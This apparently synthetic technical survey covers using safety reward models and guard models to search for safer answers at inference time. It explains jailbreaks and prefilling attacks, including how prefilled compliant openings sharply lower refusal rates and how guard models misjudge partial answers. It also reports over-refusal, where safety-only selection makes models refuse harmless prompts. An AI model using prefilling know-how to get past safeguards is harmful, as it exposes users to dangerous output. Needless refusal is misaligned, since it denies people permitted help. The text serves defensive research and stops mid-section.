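# Using safety reward models to search for and select safer answers at inference time

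## Sampling several answers and letting a safety model choose

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure randomly draws one and adds it to the text. Because the draws are random, the same request can produce different answers, and the model may refuse a harmful request once and comply the next time. Safety search uses this variation at inference time, when the model is answering a user rather than being trained. The system samples several answers, or explores several continuations of one answer. A second model scores the candidates for safety, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

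*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much refusals depend on chance by putting 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how far sampling may stray from the most likely token). A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests received more than one label.

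That range somewhat overstates the variation, because some of the changes are between refusal and partial help. With only two labels, the average over the four models falls from 25 per cent to between 11 and 18 per cent, depending on which label partial help gets. The variation is also concentrated in requests for copyrighted text, 89 per cent of which fell below Larsen's threshold for stability (at least 16 of the 20 answers with the same label). None of the 15 requests about self-harm did. Still, among requests that a model complied with at least once, an attacker would typically need to ask only about twice to get a harmful answer. An operator can also use the variation, by sampling several answers before showing one to the user.

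### The models involved

The *policy model* is the language model that writes the answers. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions; here the actions are tokens. The search doesn't change the policy model, so any gain in safety comes from choosing among answers it could already write.

A *reward model* takes a request and some answer text and returns a score, which the search tries to raise. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, sort reward models by when they give this score. An *outcome reward model* scores only finished answers, while a *process reward model* (PRM) also scores partial answers, after each reasoning step or each token. A PRM gives the search more feedback, but training it takes many more labels because each partial answer needs its own rating.

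A *guard model* is a classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, that estimates whether a text is safe. Operators usually use one to block answers it classifies as unsafe, but its estimate is a number, so it can also serve as a reward. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a Llama Guard model with 1 billion parameters to score the output of a Llama 3 policy model with 8 billion, which shows that the guard model can be much smaller than the model it scores. The guard model's scores can also be wrong, and the search has no way to detect these errors.

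### One request, four answers

Suppose a user asks for something the operator forbids, and the policy model produces the four answers below. The example and its scores are invented. The scores run from 0 (certainly unsafe) to 1 (certainly safe).

| Answer | Opening | Score of the opening | Ending | Score of the finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Declines | 0.90 | Apologises and stops | 0.93 |
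| B | Comments on the topic in general | 0.70 | Declines and suggests a safe alternative | 0.97 |
| C | Warns of the danger | 0.75 | Gives half of the forbidden detail anyway | 0.35 |
| D | Agrees | 0.10 | Gives all of it | 0.04 |

*Best-of-N* sampling independently draws N complete answers, y₁, …, y_N, and returns the one with the highest score R(x, y), where x is the request and R is the reward model. Here N is 4, an outcome reward model is enough, and the user receives B. With N = 2, the candidates might have been C and D, and best-of-N would have returned C even though it is unsafe, because it can only choose among the answers the policy model wrote.

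How much best-of-N sampling helps depends on how often the model gives unsafe answers. If each answer is unsafe with probability p, the answers are independent and the reward model never errs, then best-of-N fails only when all N answers are unsafe, which has probability p^N. Sampling four answers reduces the failure rate to about 6 per cent when p is 0.5, but only to 81 per cent when p is 0.95.

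*Beam search*, which needs a PRM, extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps only the highest-scoring ones at each step. With a beam width of two, the search starts with the same four openings, keeps A (0.90) and C (0.75), and discards B and D. The policy model then writes two endings for each remaining opening. A's endings are the plain apology (0.93) and a new one that declines and suggests an alternative (0.96). C's endings are the one in the table (0.35) and another in which the warning turns into a refusal (0.88). The search returns A with its new ending, which has the highest score.

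Beam search discarded B, the winner under best-of-N, because B's opening scored slightly lower than C's. C's opening led to both good and bad answers. However, beam search found a good answer that independent sampling had not drawn. The policy model wrote about the same amount of text in both cases (four openings and four endings), but the reward model gave eight scores instead of four.

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) values a partial answer by completing it many times and averaging the results. The request is the root of a tree, and every possible next step is a branch. The algorithm repeats four operations: selection walks down the tree to a promising unfinished answer; expansion has the policy model write a few possible next steps from there; a rollout continues one of them to the end and scores the result; and backpropagation updates the average of every partial answer along the path.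 If completions of opening B earn 0.8 on average, then B is worth 0.8, however it looks on its own. Selection must also give some attention to branches that it has hardly tried. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, use a standard rule for this, which picks the branch with the highest value of

v + c · √(ln N / n)

where v is the branch's average so far, n the number of visits to it, N here the number of visits to its parent, and c a constant, 1.5 in their runs. A branch with few visits has a small n and so gets a large bonus. They allowed 200 rounds of search per request, and they did so to produce training data. For answering at test time they used best-of-N and beam search.

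### Jailbreaks and the first few words

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks hide the request inside a story or a role. Others add a string of characters that an optimisation program has found to make compliance more likely. A *prefilling attack* leaves the request unchanged but supplies a compliant opening for the model's answer. The policy model then continues from that opening much as it would continue any other text.

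The standard explanation for why such a crude trick works comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), and it is the reason people score unfinished answers for safety. The experiments used Llama 2 and Gemma models of 7 billion parameters, which are now outdated. The researchers compared safety-trained models with base versions that had no such training, token by token, over the text of harmful answers, and found that the probabilities differed far more in the first few tokens than later on. The trained Llama 2 began with one of two stock refusal phrases on 96 per cent of 330 harmful instructions. The base Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 69 per cent of the same instructions, but when the researchers forced it to begin with a refusal phrase, that rate dropped to between 2 and 16 per cent, depending on the phrase.

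So a large part of these models' safety came from their habit of starting with a refusal. Without that opening, the rest of the answer has about as little protection as it did before training. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50 per cent.

Ordinary training does little to prevent this. People who write example answers for training don't begin a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for answers it writes itself, and a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever reaches the middle of a harmful answer, where a penalty could correct it.

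Models from 2025 have the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models including recent open ones, and found that 25 prefilled tokens cut refusals on a common benchmark from about 100 per cent to below 10. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate fell below 25 per cent at 100 tokens. Qi and colleagues had proposed training on examples that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal. This helped against short prefills, but with 500 tokens the refusal rate was down to roughly 40 per cent. These tests looked for stock phrases of refusal in the next 50 tokens, so they may miss refusals worded differently, but I would not expect that to explain drops this large.

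Prefilling requires control over the start of the answer. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machine has that control, but they can also switch off the safety search. The search therefore matters where a hosted service lets customers write the opening words while the operator controls the sampling. At least one company has been restricting prefilling. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that Claude Opus 4.6, launched in February 2026, does not support prefilled answers, and that a prefill can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October. The notes don't include a reason. Prefilling remains a useful stress test because many optimised jailbreaks are designed to produce the same compliant opening indirectly, and random sampling sometimes produces one by accident.

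The attack also exposes a weakness in checking only finished answers. All N answers in best-of-N start from the same compliant words, so p is high for each, and the operator must generate all N in full before learning that they are all bad. If the service shows text to the user as the model writes it, a guard model that reads only finished answers may also flag the harmful part after it has reached the user. A search that scores partial answers can drop a harmful continuation after a few tokens and use its compute on continuations that turn away from the harmful request.

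### Measuring safety and compute

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer, so lower is safer. A judge, now usually another language model, decides which answers count as harmful, and judges sometimes disagree. In Larsen's experiment, two judge models choosing among three labels agreed on 89 per cent of the answers that both had read. A small difference in ASR between two papers that used different judges therefore means little.

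ASR also treats every harmful answer alike, whether it contains working instructions or vague nonsense. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that the evaluation methods of the time made jailbreaks look much more effective than human judges thought they were. Their benchmark, StrongReject, asks the judge whether the model refused, and how specific and how convincing the answer was on scales from 1 to 5. The judge's instructions, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints, are to choose the higher mark when in doubt. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula that combines the marks:

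score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Refusal is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it did not, and the marks for specificity and convincingness are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The *goodness score* in STAIR is 1 minus the StrongReject score, so higher is safer. For example, if an answer complies and gets 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness, the marks become 0.75 and 1, the StrongReject score is 0.875, and the goodness score is 0.125. A refusal gets a goodness score of 1. An answer that agrees to help but says nothing specific or convincing also gets 1, so an answer without usable harmful content can score high even if the model did not refuse.

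*Inference compute* is the amount of arithmetic used to produce one answer, measured here in TFLOP (trillions of operations on decimal numbers). The usual rule of thumb is two operations per parameter per token, so a model with 8 billion parameters uses about 0.016 TFLOP per token, or roughly 5 TFLOP for a 300-token answer. Best-of-16 uses 16 times as much, plus the compute needed to run the reward model.

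### From mathematics to safety

Sampling many answers and letting a trained model choose among them predates its use for safety. Pan and colleagues trace the approach to a 2021 paper by Cobbe and colleagues, who trained a verifier to pick correct solutions to school mathematics problems. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained a PRM on human labels for each step of a solution. Methods for safety followed in 2025, with STAIR in February and Saffron, the method in *SAFFRON-1*, in June.

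The method's success in mathematics does not guarantee that it will work for safety. A mathematics problem has one right answer, so a system can check its choice against the result most samples agree on. Qiu and colleagues point out that a harmful request has no single right reply, so the search has to rely on the reward model alone. Most of the safety experiments also used open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Whether the method is worth using depends on how much safer the chosen answer becomes as inference compute grows, how much that compute costs the operator, and how much longer users have to wait.

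## How models that score the safety of unfinished answers are trained

A score for an unfinished answer can measure either how harmful the text is so far or how harmful the answer is likely to be once the policy model has finished it. Opening C in the example above warns the user of the danger, which is harmless in itself, so its present harm is close to 0. But if the policy model finishes this opening ten times and six of the endings reveal the forbidden detail, the expected harm is 0.6, and a search that keeps the opening will probably waste computation.

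Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, write expected harm as

V(x, y₁…yₜ) = E[ O(x, y₁…yₜ + ending) ]

where x is the request, y₁…yₜ are the first t tokens of the answer, O is a safety judge that gives a finished answer a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and E is the average over the endings that a language model might write. Rollouts in MCTS estimate the same kind of average. It depends on who writes the endings: an opening that a cautious model would turn into a refusal may have high expected harm with a more compliant model. A scorer trained on one model's endings can therefore misjudge another's.

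Harmful detail in the visible text stays there however the answer ends, so high present harm generally implies high expected harm, but high expected harm doesn't imply high present harm. In mathematics, a later step can repair an earlier mistake, as Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. For every step, their mathematics PRM predicts both the chance that the step breaks a valid argument and the chance that it repairs a broken one. A later refusal can't repair an answer in this way if the user has already read the dangerous part.

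Even harm that is already present can be hard to label without knowing what follows. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled individual sentences in the reasoning of jailbroken models. A sentence saying that an activity is illegal counts as acknowledging a risk if the model then refuses, and as a token disclaimer if it complies, so someone who has read only that far can't tell which label applies.

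A search has to decide which partial answers to extend, so the expected harm of the finished answer is more useful to it than the harm already present in the text. Present harm is near zero for every candidate until one turns harmful, so it can't separate good openings from bad ones. Labels for expected harm are hard to get because a person or a model has to write the endings and judge them.

### Learning a value from search trees

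STAIR's PRM gets its labels from the trees that MCTS builds. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to reason in clearly marked steps before answering, using just under 20,000 examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each node of the tree is one reasoning step, and the model expands it by writing four possible next steps.

The same model then rates the final answer of each rollout. It gives a mark from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and a verdict of safe or unsafe, and a program rescales both to run from −1 to 1. With H for helpfulness and S for safety, the reward is

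R = SH + 2S

| Final answer | S | H | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe but unhelpful, such as a bare refusal | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Unsafe and unhelpful | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unsafe and helpful, such as working instructions | −1 | 1 | −3 |

Zhang and colleagues wanted the reward to have three properties:

- Every safe answer earns more than every unsafe one.
- Helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one.
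- If one of the two ratings stays fixed at a suitable value, differences in reward equal differences in the other rating, so the search behaves like ordinary MCTS with a single goal.

The plain sum S + H lacks the first two. It would give 0 to both a bare refusal and working instructions for something dangerous, and it would score a harmful answer higher for being more helpful.

To find a formula with the required properties, they assumed that the effect of helpfulness on the reward depends only on safety, through some function F(S), so the reward must have the form F(S)·H + G(S). The third property requires F to equal 1 at the fixed value chosen for S. It also requires G(S) to be S − C·F(S), plus any constant, where C is the fixed value chosen for H. The second property requires F(S) to have the same sign as S. The simplest choice is F(S) = S with C = −1 and no added constant, which gives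 SH + 2S. This formula also has the first property, that the reward always has the same sign as S, because it equals S(H + 2) and H + 2 is always between 1 and 3.

If four rollouts through a partial answer score 3, 1, 1 and −3, backpropagation gives it their average, 0.5. But averaging weakens the first property. A partial answer that leads to a safe and helpful ending three times in four, and to an unsafe and helpful one otherwise, has a value of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. This beats the value of 1 for a partial answer that always ends in a bare refusal. The riskier one scores higher as long as fewer than a third of its endings are unsafe. This matters most for borderline requests, where a safe answer can also be very helpful. The averages are also somewhat too high, because MCTS, unlike ordinary sampling, returns more often to branches that have scored well.

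The PRM learns from comparisons between these values. Zhang and colleagues paired partial answers that were at the same depth in a tree and had clearly different values, then marked the one with the higher value as preferred. The paired answers did not need to share their earlier steps. The researchers also included pairs of finished answers so that the PRM could compare answers with different numbers of steps. Three rounds of search and training produced 70,000 pairs in all.

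For each pair, training minimises the *Bradley-Terry* loss, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_w is the PRM's score for the preferred partial answer, r_l is its score for the other, and σ turns the difference r_w − r_l into a probability that the first is better. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The PRM can therefore rank candidates, but its scores have no natural cut-off between safe and unsafe, so an operator who also wanted to block answers below some score would have to find the threshold separately.

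The PRM started as the policy model from the last round of training, so it is as large as that model. Zhang and colleagues replaced the output layer, which gives token probabilities, with one that gives a single number, and trained the model on the pairs once. InferenceGuard, a beam-search method from 2025, also learns to score partial answers but uses a small critic network.

Self-rating makes the labels easy to produce because no person or outside model has to judge the rollouts, but the judge has the same weaknesses as the policy model. If a jailbreak disguises a harmful request well enough that the model answers it, the same model may also rate the answer as safe, and the tree will then assign a high value to the steps that led there. Zhang and colleagues tested the PRM by using it to guide searches, which made answers safer. This is good evidence that the scores are useful on average,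 but it doesn't show how often they are wrong.

The ratings also cover only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, scored the two separately for 15 reasoning models. They found "leaks", in which harmful reasoning comes before a safe answer, and "escapes", in which harmless-looking reasoning comes before a harmful answer. In every model, the reasoning was on average more harmful than the answer, but by at most about 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 5. STAIR's reward would not penalise a leak, which is reasonable if the reasoning stays hidden but not if users can see it.

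### Using a guard model on partial answers

The second route can do without new training. A typical guard model is itself a language model. It reads the request and the answer, and then writes "safe" or "unsafe". Just before it writes, it has a probability for each of those tokens, and a program can turn them into a score:

score = P(safe) / (P(safe) + P(unsafe))

If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, for example, the score is 0.75. A search needs this score to rank candidates. In *THINKSAFE* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues use Llama Guard to filter training data, which requires only a safe or unsafe verdict. Google's ShieldGemma checks one policy at a time, so *AERIC* (2026) runs it once for each of four policies and uses the highest probability of a violation.

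A guard model can be given an unfinished answer to score. In its experiments, *AERIC* reruns guard models after every eight new tokens. But a guard model trained on complete conversations has been trained on few texts that stop mid-sentence, so its scores for such texts may be unreliable.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy classifiers lose on partial answers when they are trained only on complete ones. They collected 41,944 answers from seven open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label them, fine-tuned five classifiers on the complete answers, and tested them on partial ones. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and would be about 0.04 for random guessing on this data, because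 few of the answers are harmful. With the first 30 per cent of each answer, the classifiers scored about 85 to 95 per cent as high as they did on full answers. For four of the five, most of the improvement up to that point came within the first 10 per cent.

A mismatch in the definition of harm lowered scores far more. Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.25 on complete answers without fine-tuning and 0.89 after it, the best result of the five. Part of the gap arises because Llama Guard had learned a different definition from that of Mishra and colleagues, who counted compliance with any malicious intent as harmful, including attempts to override a model's instructions. An operator with unusual rules would face the same problem.

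These results are encouraging for search, but they probably overstate how well guard models would work under a prefilling attack. The first few words of an ordinary answer often show whether the model is refusing, and a classifier needs little else. A prefilling attack makes every candidate begin with compliance, so those words no longer help distinguish safe candidates from unsafe ones. The test also pooled answers to 1,000 different requests, many of them harmless, so a classifier could use the request to help predict whether an answer was safe. That doesn't help in a search, which has to rank continuations for the same request.

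According to *SentGuard* (2026), guard models that judge every token give unstable verdicts and frequent false alarms, especially on long reasoning where evidence of harm builds up slowly. *SentGuard* therefore trains a guard model on text that ends at sentence boundaries. *FreoStream* (2026) reports that guard models block harmless answers on sensitive topics and become weaker against jailbreaks because they can't see the rest of the answer. A search could reduce false alarms by scoring only at the ends of sentences, but it would then detect harm later.

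Several groups have trained guard models specifically for partial text, usually so that a service can stop an answer while the user is reading it. These models are effectively process reward models (PRMs), though they aren't called that. Two of them show how labels differ depending on whether they measure harm already present in the text or harm expected later.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, including a version called Stream that judges every token. To label an unsafe answer, the team had several language models continue it from each token, and an ordinary guard model judged the results. A token qualified as unsafe if at least 85 per cent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. The team found that this test could overestimate the risk, because models sometimes continue harmless text in a harmful way, so they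 added the condition that a much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, must also judge the text up to that token unsafe without guessing what came next. Every token from the first one that met both conditions was labelled harmful, so the labels mark harm already present in the text.

Unlike the Qwen team, Kavumba and colleagues train their guard model, StreamGuard, to predict the average verdict over 16 continuations of each partial answer. Four Llama and Qwen models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, generate four continuations each. This avoids the common shortcut of labeling every part of a harmful answer as harmful, even an opening "The".

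In a test on 813 harmful answers, the 8-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard raised the alarm by the end of the first harmful passage in 92.6 per cent of them and missed 4.9 per cent entirely. Qwen3Guard-Stream, at the same size and on its stricter setting, caught 89.9 per cent by that point and missed 7.9 per cent. The false alarm rates on harmless answers that resemble harmful ones were almost equal, at 4.5 and 4.6 per cent. This is only weak evidence that expected harm is the better target, because the two models also differ in their training data and in the language model they started from. In addition, the harmful passage was the first sentence in 91 per cent of the test answers, so a forecast had little chance to help.

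A general language model can also be prompted for either score without being trained to give it. As a baseline, *ForeSight* (2026) prompts a model to predict from the beginning of a reply whether the complete reply would count as harmful, and to answer "harmless" if the text is too short or ambiguous. That default suits a system that interrupts users, but a search could not use it to tell early openings apart, because they would all be labeled harmless.

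### Labelling particular kinds of error

The third route is to define the types of error in advance and label each step according to whether it contains them. *AURA* (Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) does this for advice that leads to accidents. In its example, an assistant suggests that a driver reply to a text message straight away. The suggestion is dangerous because the user is driving, but it contains no forbidden information, so a guard model that looks for dangerous topics might well pass it.

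AffordRanker, a process reward model (PRM), starts from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and checks each reasoning step for two types of error. A *procedural coherence error* is a break in the argument, such as a skipped step or an unsupported conclusion. An affordance is an action that a situation makes possible, and an *affordance violation* is a step that relies on an action likely to cause harm in that situation.

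The training data came almost entirely from language models. Adak and colleagues expanded about 2,550 short descriptions into scenes of around 250 words, each with two people doing different things. They generated 7,506 questions about these scenes. Some were ordinary requests for help with a task, and others implied damage to property or physical harm to people. Language models wrote 15,011 answers with up to seven steps each. GPT-4o then labelled every step for coherence errors and affordance violations, given the scene, the question and the earlier steps. A second check by a language model removed answers with at least two doubtful labels. About 30 per cent of the steps had a coherence error, and 45 per cent had an affordance violation.

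Human annotators checked 50 examples from each of the three question categories. They judged whether the question was harmful and whether the whole answer was safe and helpful, and they agreed moderately well on the answers. They did not check the labels for individual steps that AffordRanker learns.

On held-out test data with equal numbers of good and bad steps, AffordRanker achieved an F1 score of 0.82 for safety and 0.88 for coherence. (F1 combines the share of flagged steps that are bad with the share of bad steps that are flagged, and 1 is perfect.) With the natural proportions of good and bad steps, the scores were 0.81 and 0.83. PRMs trained for general or mathematical reasoning scored between 0.31 and 0.37 for safety, and the best model trained on human safety preferences scored 0.65. The comparison favours AffordRanker, since it was the only model that had learned GPT-4o's way of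 applying these definitions. But the results do show that a PRM that detects bad logic won't necessarily detect danger.

AffordRanker's F1 for safety was 0.94 at the first step and 0.93 at the last, but only about 0.73 to 0.76 at steps two to four. This is awkward for beam search, which discards candidates at those middle steps. AffordRanker also misclassified over 28 per cent of the examples involving physical harm, compared with under 12 per cent for ordinary tasks. Many of its mistakes involved dangers that the text implied but did not name, such as a hike along an exposed ridge in a thunderstorm.

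AURA generates up to eight complete answers, averages AffordRanker's scores over the steps of each, and returns the answer with the highest average. It does not prune unfinished answers. The paper uses the same symbols for errors, where 1 is bad, and for rewards, where higher is better, so the selection presumably reverses the labels. Averaging is lenient because an answer with one dangerous step and six safe ones loses only a seventh of its safety score, although the dangerous step may be enough to hurt someone. Scoring each answer by its worst step would be stricter.

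AURA also has the policy model criticise two draft answers before it writes the candidates, so the PRM accounts for only part of the improvement. On CoSafe, a set of multi-turn jailbreaks, Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 16 per cent. Selection with AffordRanker alone reduced it to 12 per cent, and adding the self-criticism reduced it to 10 per cent.

### Label sources, noise and model size

| Scorer | What it estimates | Source of the labels | Parameters |
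|---|---|---|---|
| STAIR's PRM | Expected safety and helpfulness | The policy model rates its own final answers | 8 billion |
| Llama Guard on partial answers | Harm, learned from complete conversations | Labels for whole texts | 1 to 12 billion |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Present harm | Rollouts, checked by a larger model | 0.6 to 8 billion |
| StreamGuard | Expected harm | A guard model judges 16 continuations | 1 to 8 billion |
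| AffordRanker | Two types of error in each step | GPT-4o, checked by a language model | 7 billion |

Labels based on rollouts contain random noise. If the true expected harm is 0.5 and the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on 16 independent continuations, the estimate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16), or about 0.13. A single label therefore can't reliably separate an opening with an expected harm of 0.5 from one with 0.6. Training on many examples averages out much of this noise, but neither more examples nor more rollouts remove the judge's systematic errors. An 8-billion-parameter guard model, Qwen3Guard, judged StreamGuard's continuations, so StreamGuard will tend to repeat that model's mistakes.

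Step labels avoid the noise of rollouts but depend heavily on one model's judgement. They have also become very cheap. Kakkar and colleagues spent $22.38 to label 56,931 sentences for *HarmThoughts* with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. People labelled only 691 sentences, which the researchers used to refine the definitions and as examples for the model. At that price, cost is no longer a strong reason to prefer an outcome reward model to a PRM, and checking whether the labels are right is a harder problem than paying for them.

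The training text can also cause errors. *Kelp* (2025) criticises earlier guard models that score every token for being trained and tested on public datasets instead of the output of the model they were meant to protect. STAIR avoids this by building its trees from the policy model's own text, but an operator who changes the policy model may need to build new trees.

*HarmThoughts* is the closest thing to a benchmark for safety PRMs, and its results suggest how much detail a scorer can provide. It contains 1,018 pieces of reasoning from four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with each sentence labelled as one of 16 types, such as suppressing a refusal or breaking a harmful task into steps. Classifiers that read a model's internal activations had F1 scores between 0.70 and just over 0.85 when they only had to separate harmful sentences from safe ones, but between 0.25 and 0.50 with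 all 16 types. A fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached 0.64, compared with 0.56 for the best model without fine-tuning. The test is somewhat unfair to these classifiers because they saw each sentence alone, while Claude had labelled it with the whole text in view.

A scorer that does well on *HarmThoughts* may still guide a search poorly. The benchmark contains only reasoning that is at least partly harmful, so it can't test whether a scorer would give a higher score to a continuation that ends in a refusal than to one that doesn't. The 813 answers used to compare StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard are also all harmful. A more direct test would be to score two continuations of the same partial answer, finish each one many times, and check whether the continuation with the safer endings had received the higher safety score.

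The size of the scorer seems to matter much less than its labels, at least up to 8 billion parameters. StreamGuard's average F1 on partial answers rose only from 80.2 to 81.9 out of 100 when the model grew from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. In experiments by Mishra and colleagues, fine-tuning more than tripled Llama Guard's result without changing its size. A small scorer is therefore almost as accurate as a large one, and an operator can call it more often for the same inference compute.

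## Choosing among finished answers when helpfulness and safety conflict

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a safety scorer, and it predates the safety search papers of 2025. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) trained a model to predict which replies human attackers had found less harmful. A chatbot then wrote 16 replies at a time, and the attackers saw only the two with the best harmlessness scores. The study tested only samples of 16, so its results don't show how many replies are enough.

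### How far selection can move the answers

Best-of-N gives each possible answer a new probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive it for the case where no two answers have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a single answer from the policy model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All N answers score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N, and all of them score lower with probability F⁻(y)^N. The system therefore returns y with probability

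π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

If the policy model never writes y, F(y) and F⁻(y) are equal and the result is zero. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely, so rare answers remain fairly rare. If a jailbroken model refuses once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-16 returns a refusal at most 1.6 per cent of the time, even with a perfect reward model.

The usual measure of the overall shift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of its probability under best-of-N divided by its probability under the policy model, then average over the answers that best-of-N returns. Beirami and colleagues proved that

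KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). So, on a geometric average, an answer that best-of-16 returns is at most about six times as likely as it was before selection. The bound grows slowly with N, reaching 4.55 nats at N = 256.

Earlier papers treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues disprove that with a model that has only two possible answers, each with probability one half. Best-of-N returns the better one with probability 1 − 2^(−N), so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that samples rarely repeat. A model that often refuses in the same few words produces repeated samples, so in safety applications the true divergence may be well below the bound. *Information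 Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound differently.

When the divergence from the policy model is small, the chosen answers remain typical of that model, so its general abilities should mostly survive. But a small divergence doesn't guarantee safety, because selection can also make an unsafe answer up to N times as likely if the safety model wrongly scores it as safe.

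### What a safety-only score selects

If the score measures only safety, the selected answer will often be a refusal, because a refusal contains very little that could be harmful. That is usually acceptable for a dangerous request, but it makes the assistant less useful when the request is harmless, and sampling more answers makes the problem worse. Suppose the policy model wrongly refuses a harmless question 2 per cent of the time, and the safety score always ranks refusals first. Best-of-16 then refuses with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or 28 per cent, and best-of-64 refuses 73 per cent of the time. Real scores are less consistent, so these figures are a worst case.

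The usual test for over-refusal is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 that are unsafe. One safe prompt asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. *Safe Transformer* (2026) describes a model with a built-in safety classifier that refused 99.5 per cent of the unsafe prompts but answered only 32 per cent of the safe ones. Ordinary benchmarks can miss this problem. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences led to refusals on fewer than 1 per cent of science, mathematics and programming questions, but raised the refusal rate on XSTest by about 8 and 16 percentage points. None of these defences selects among sampled answers, but a safety score used for selection could also favour refusals when a safe prompt looks dangerous.

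Studies of selection have mostly not checked for it:

- Qiu and colleagues tested Saffron on two sets of harmful requests and judged the quality of its answers from examples. Those answers were more varied than the ones from a model trained to resist prefilling, which began with the same sentence 77 per cent of the time. Some also pointed the user to help. But every example was a reply to a harmful request.
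- Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, used 714 adversarial test prompts.
- Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, measured helpfulness as well as safety, but not on harmless prompts that look dangerous.
- Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, did use XSTest, but to test the models that score answers and not the answers that best-of-N selects.

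Pandit and colleagues found that results depend heavily on the scorer. They compared their own cost model (a reward model whose score rises with harm) with one from Safe RLHF, a 2023 training method by Dai and colleagues that learns separate scores for helpfulness and harm. On answers from the language model that Pandit and colleagues had trained, their cost model handled 241 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts correctly, while the Safe RLHF cost model handled 86. In another test, on 1,000 labelled answers, the Safe RLHF cost model caught all 534 unsafe answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. Pandit and colleagues' cost model, trained for this test on the same data as the Safe RLHF one, flagged 22 safe answers and missed 8 unsafe ones.

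Cost models can score safe answers as unsafe, which Pandit and colleagues attribute to the use of comparisons in training. When a cost model learns from two harmless answers, the loss pushes up the cost of the slightly worse one. K answers give K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K labels of safe or unsafe, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In their toy calculation, five answers are enough to make the model score a safe one as unsafe. They also found that the older model reacted to keywords. It scored one refusal as unsafe, apparently because it called the requested activity dangerous and unethical. A search that used such a score would favour refusals that give no explanation.

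False alarms of this kind do less damage in best-of-N, which needs only the order of the scores, than in a filter.

### Filtering first, or adding the scores

To avoid needless refusals, the system needs a second score for helpfulness. A good answer has a high helpfulness score r and a low cost c. In an example with invented answers and scores, a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the policy model writes four answers.

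| Answer | Content | Helpfulness r | Cost c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to discuss it | 1 | 0.01 |
| General advice | Says to read labels and never mix products | 4 | 0.05 |
| Full warning | Names the dangerous combinations and gives first aid | 8 | 0.20 |
| Recipe | Adds how to produce as much gas as possible | 9 | 0.70 |

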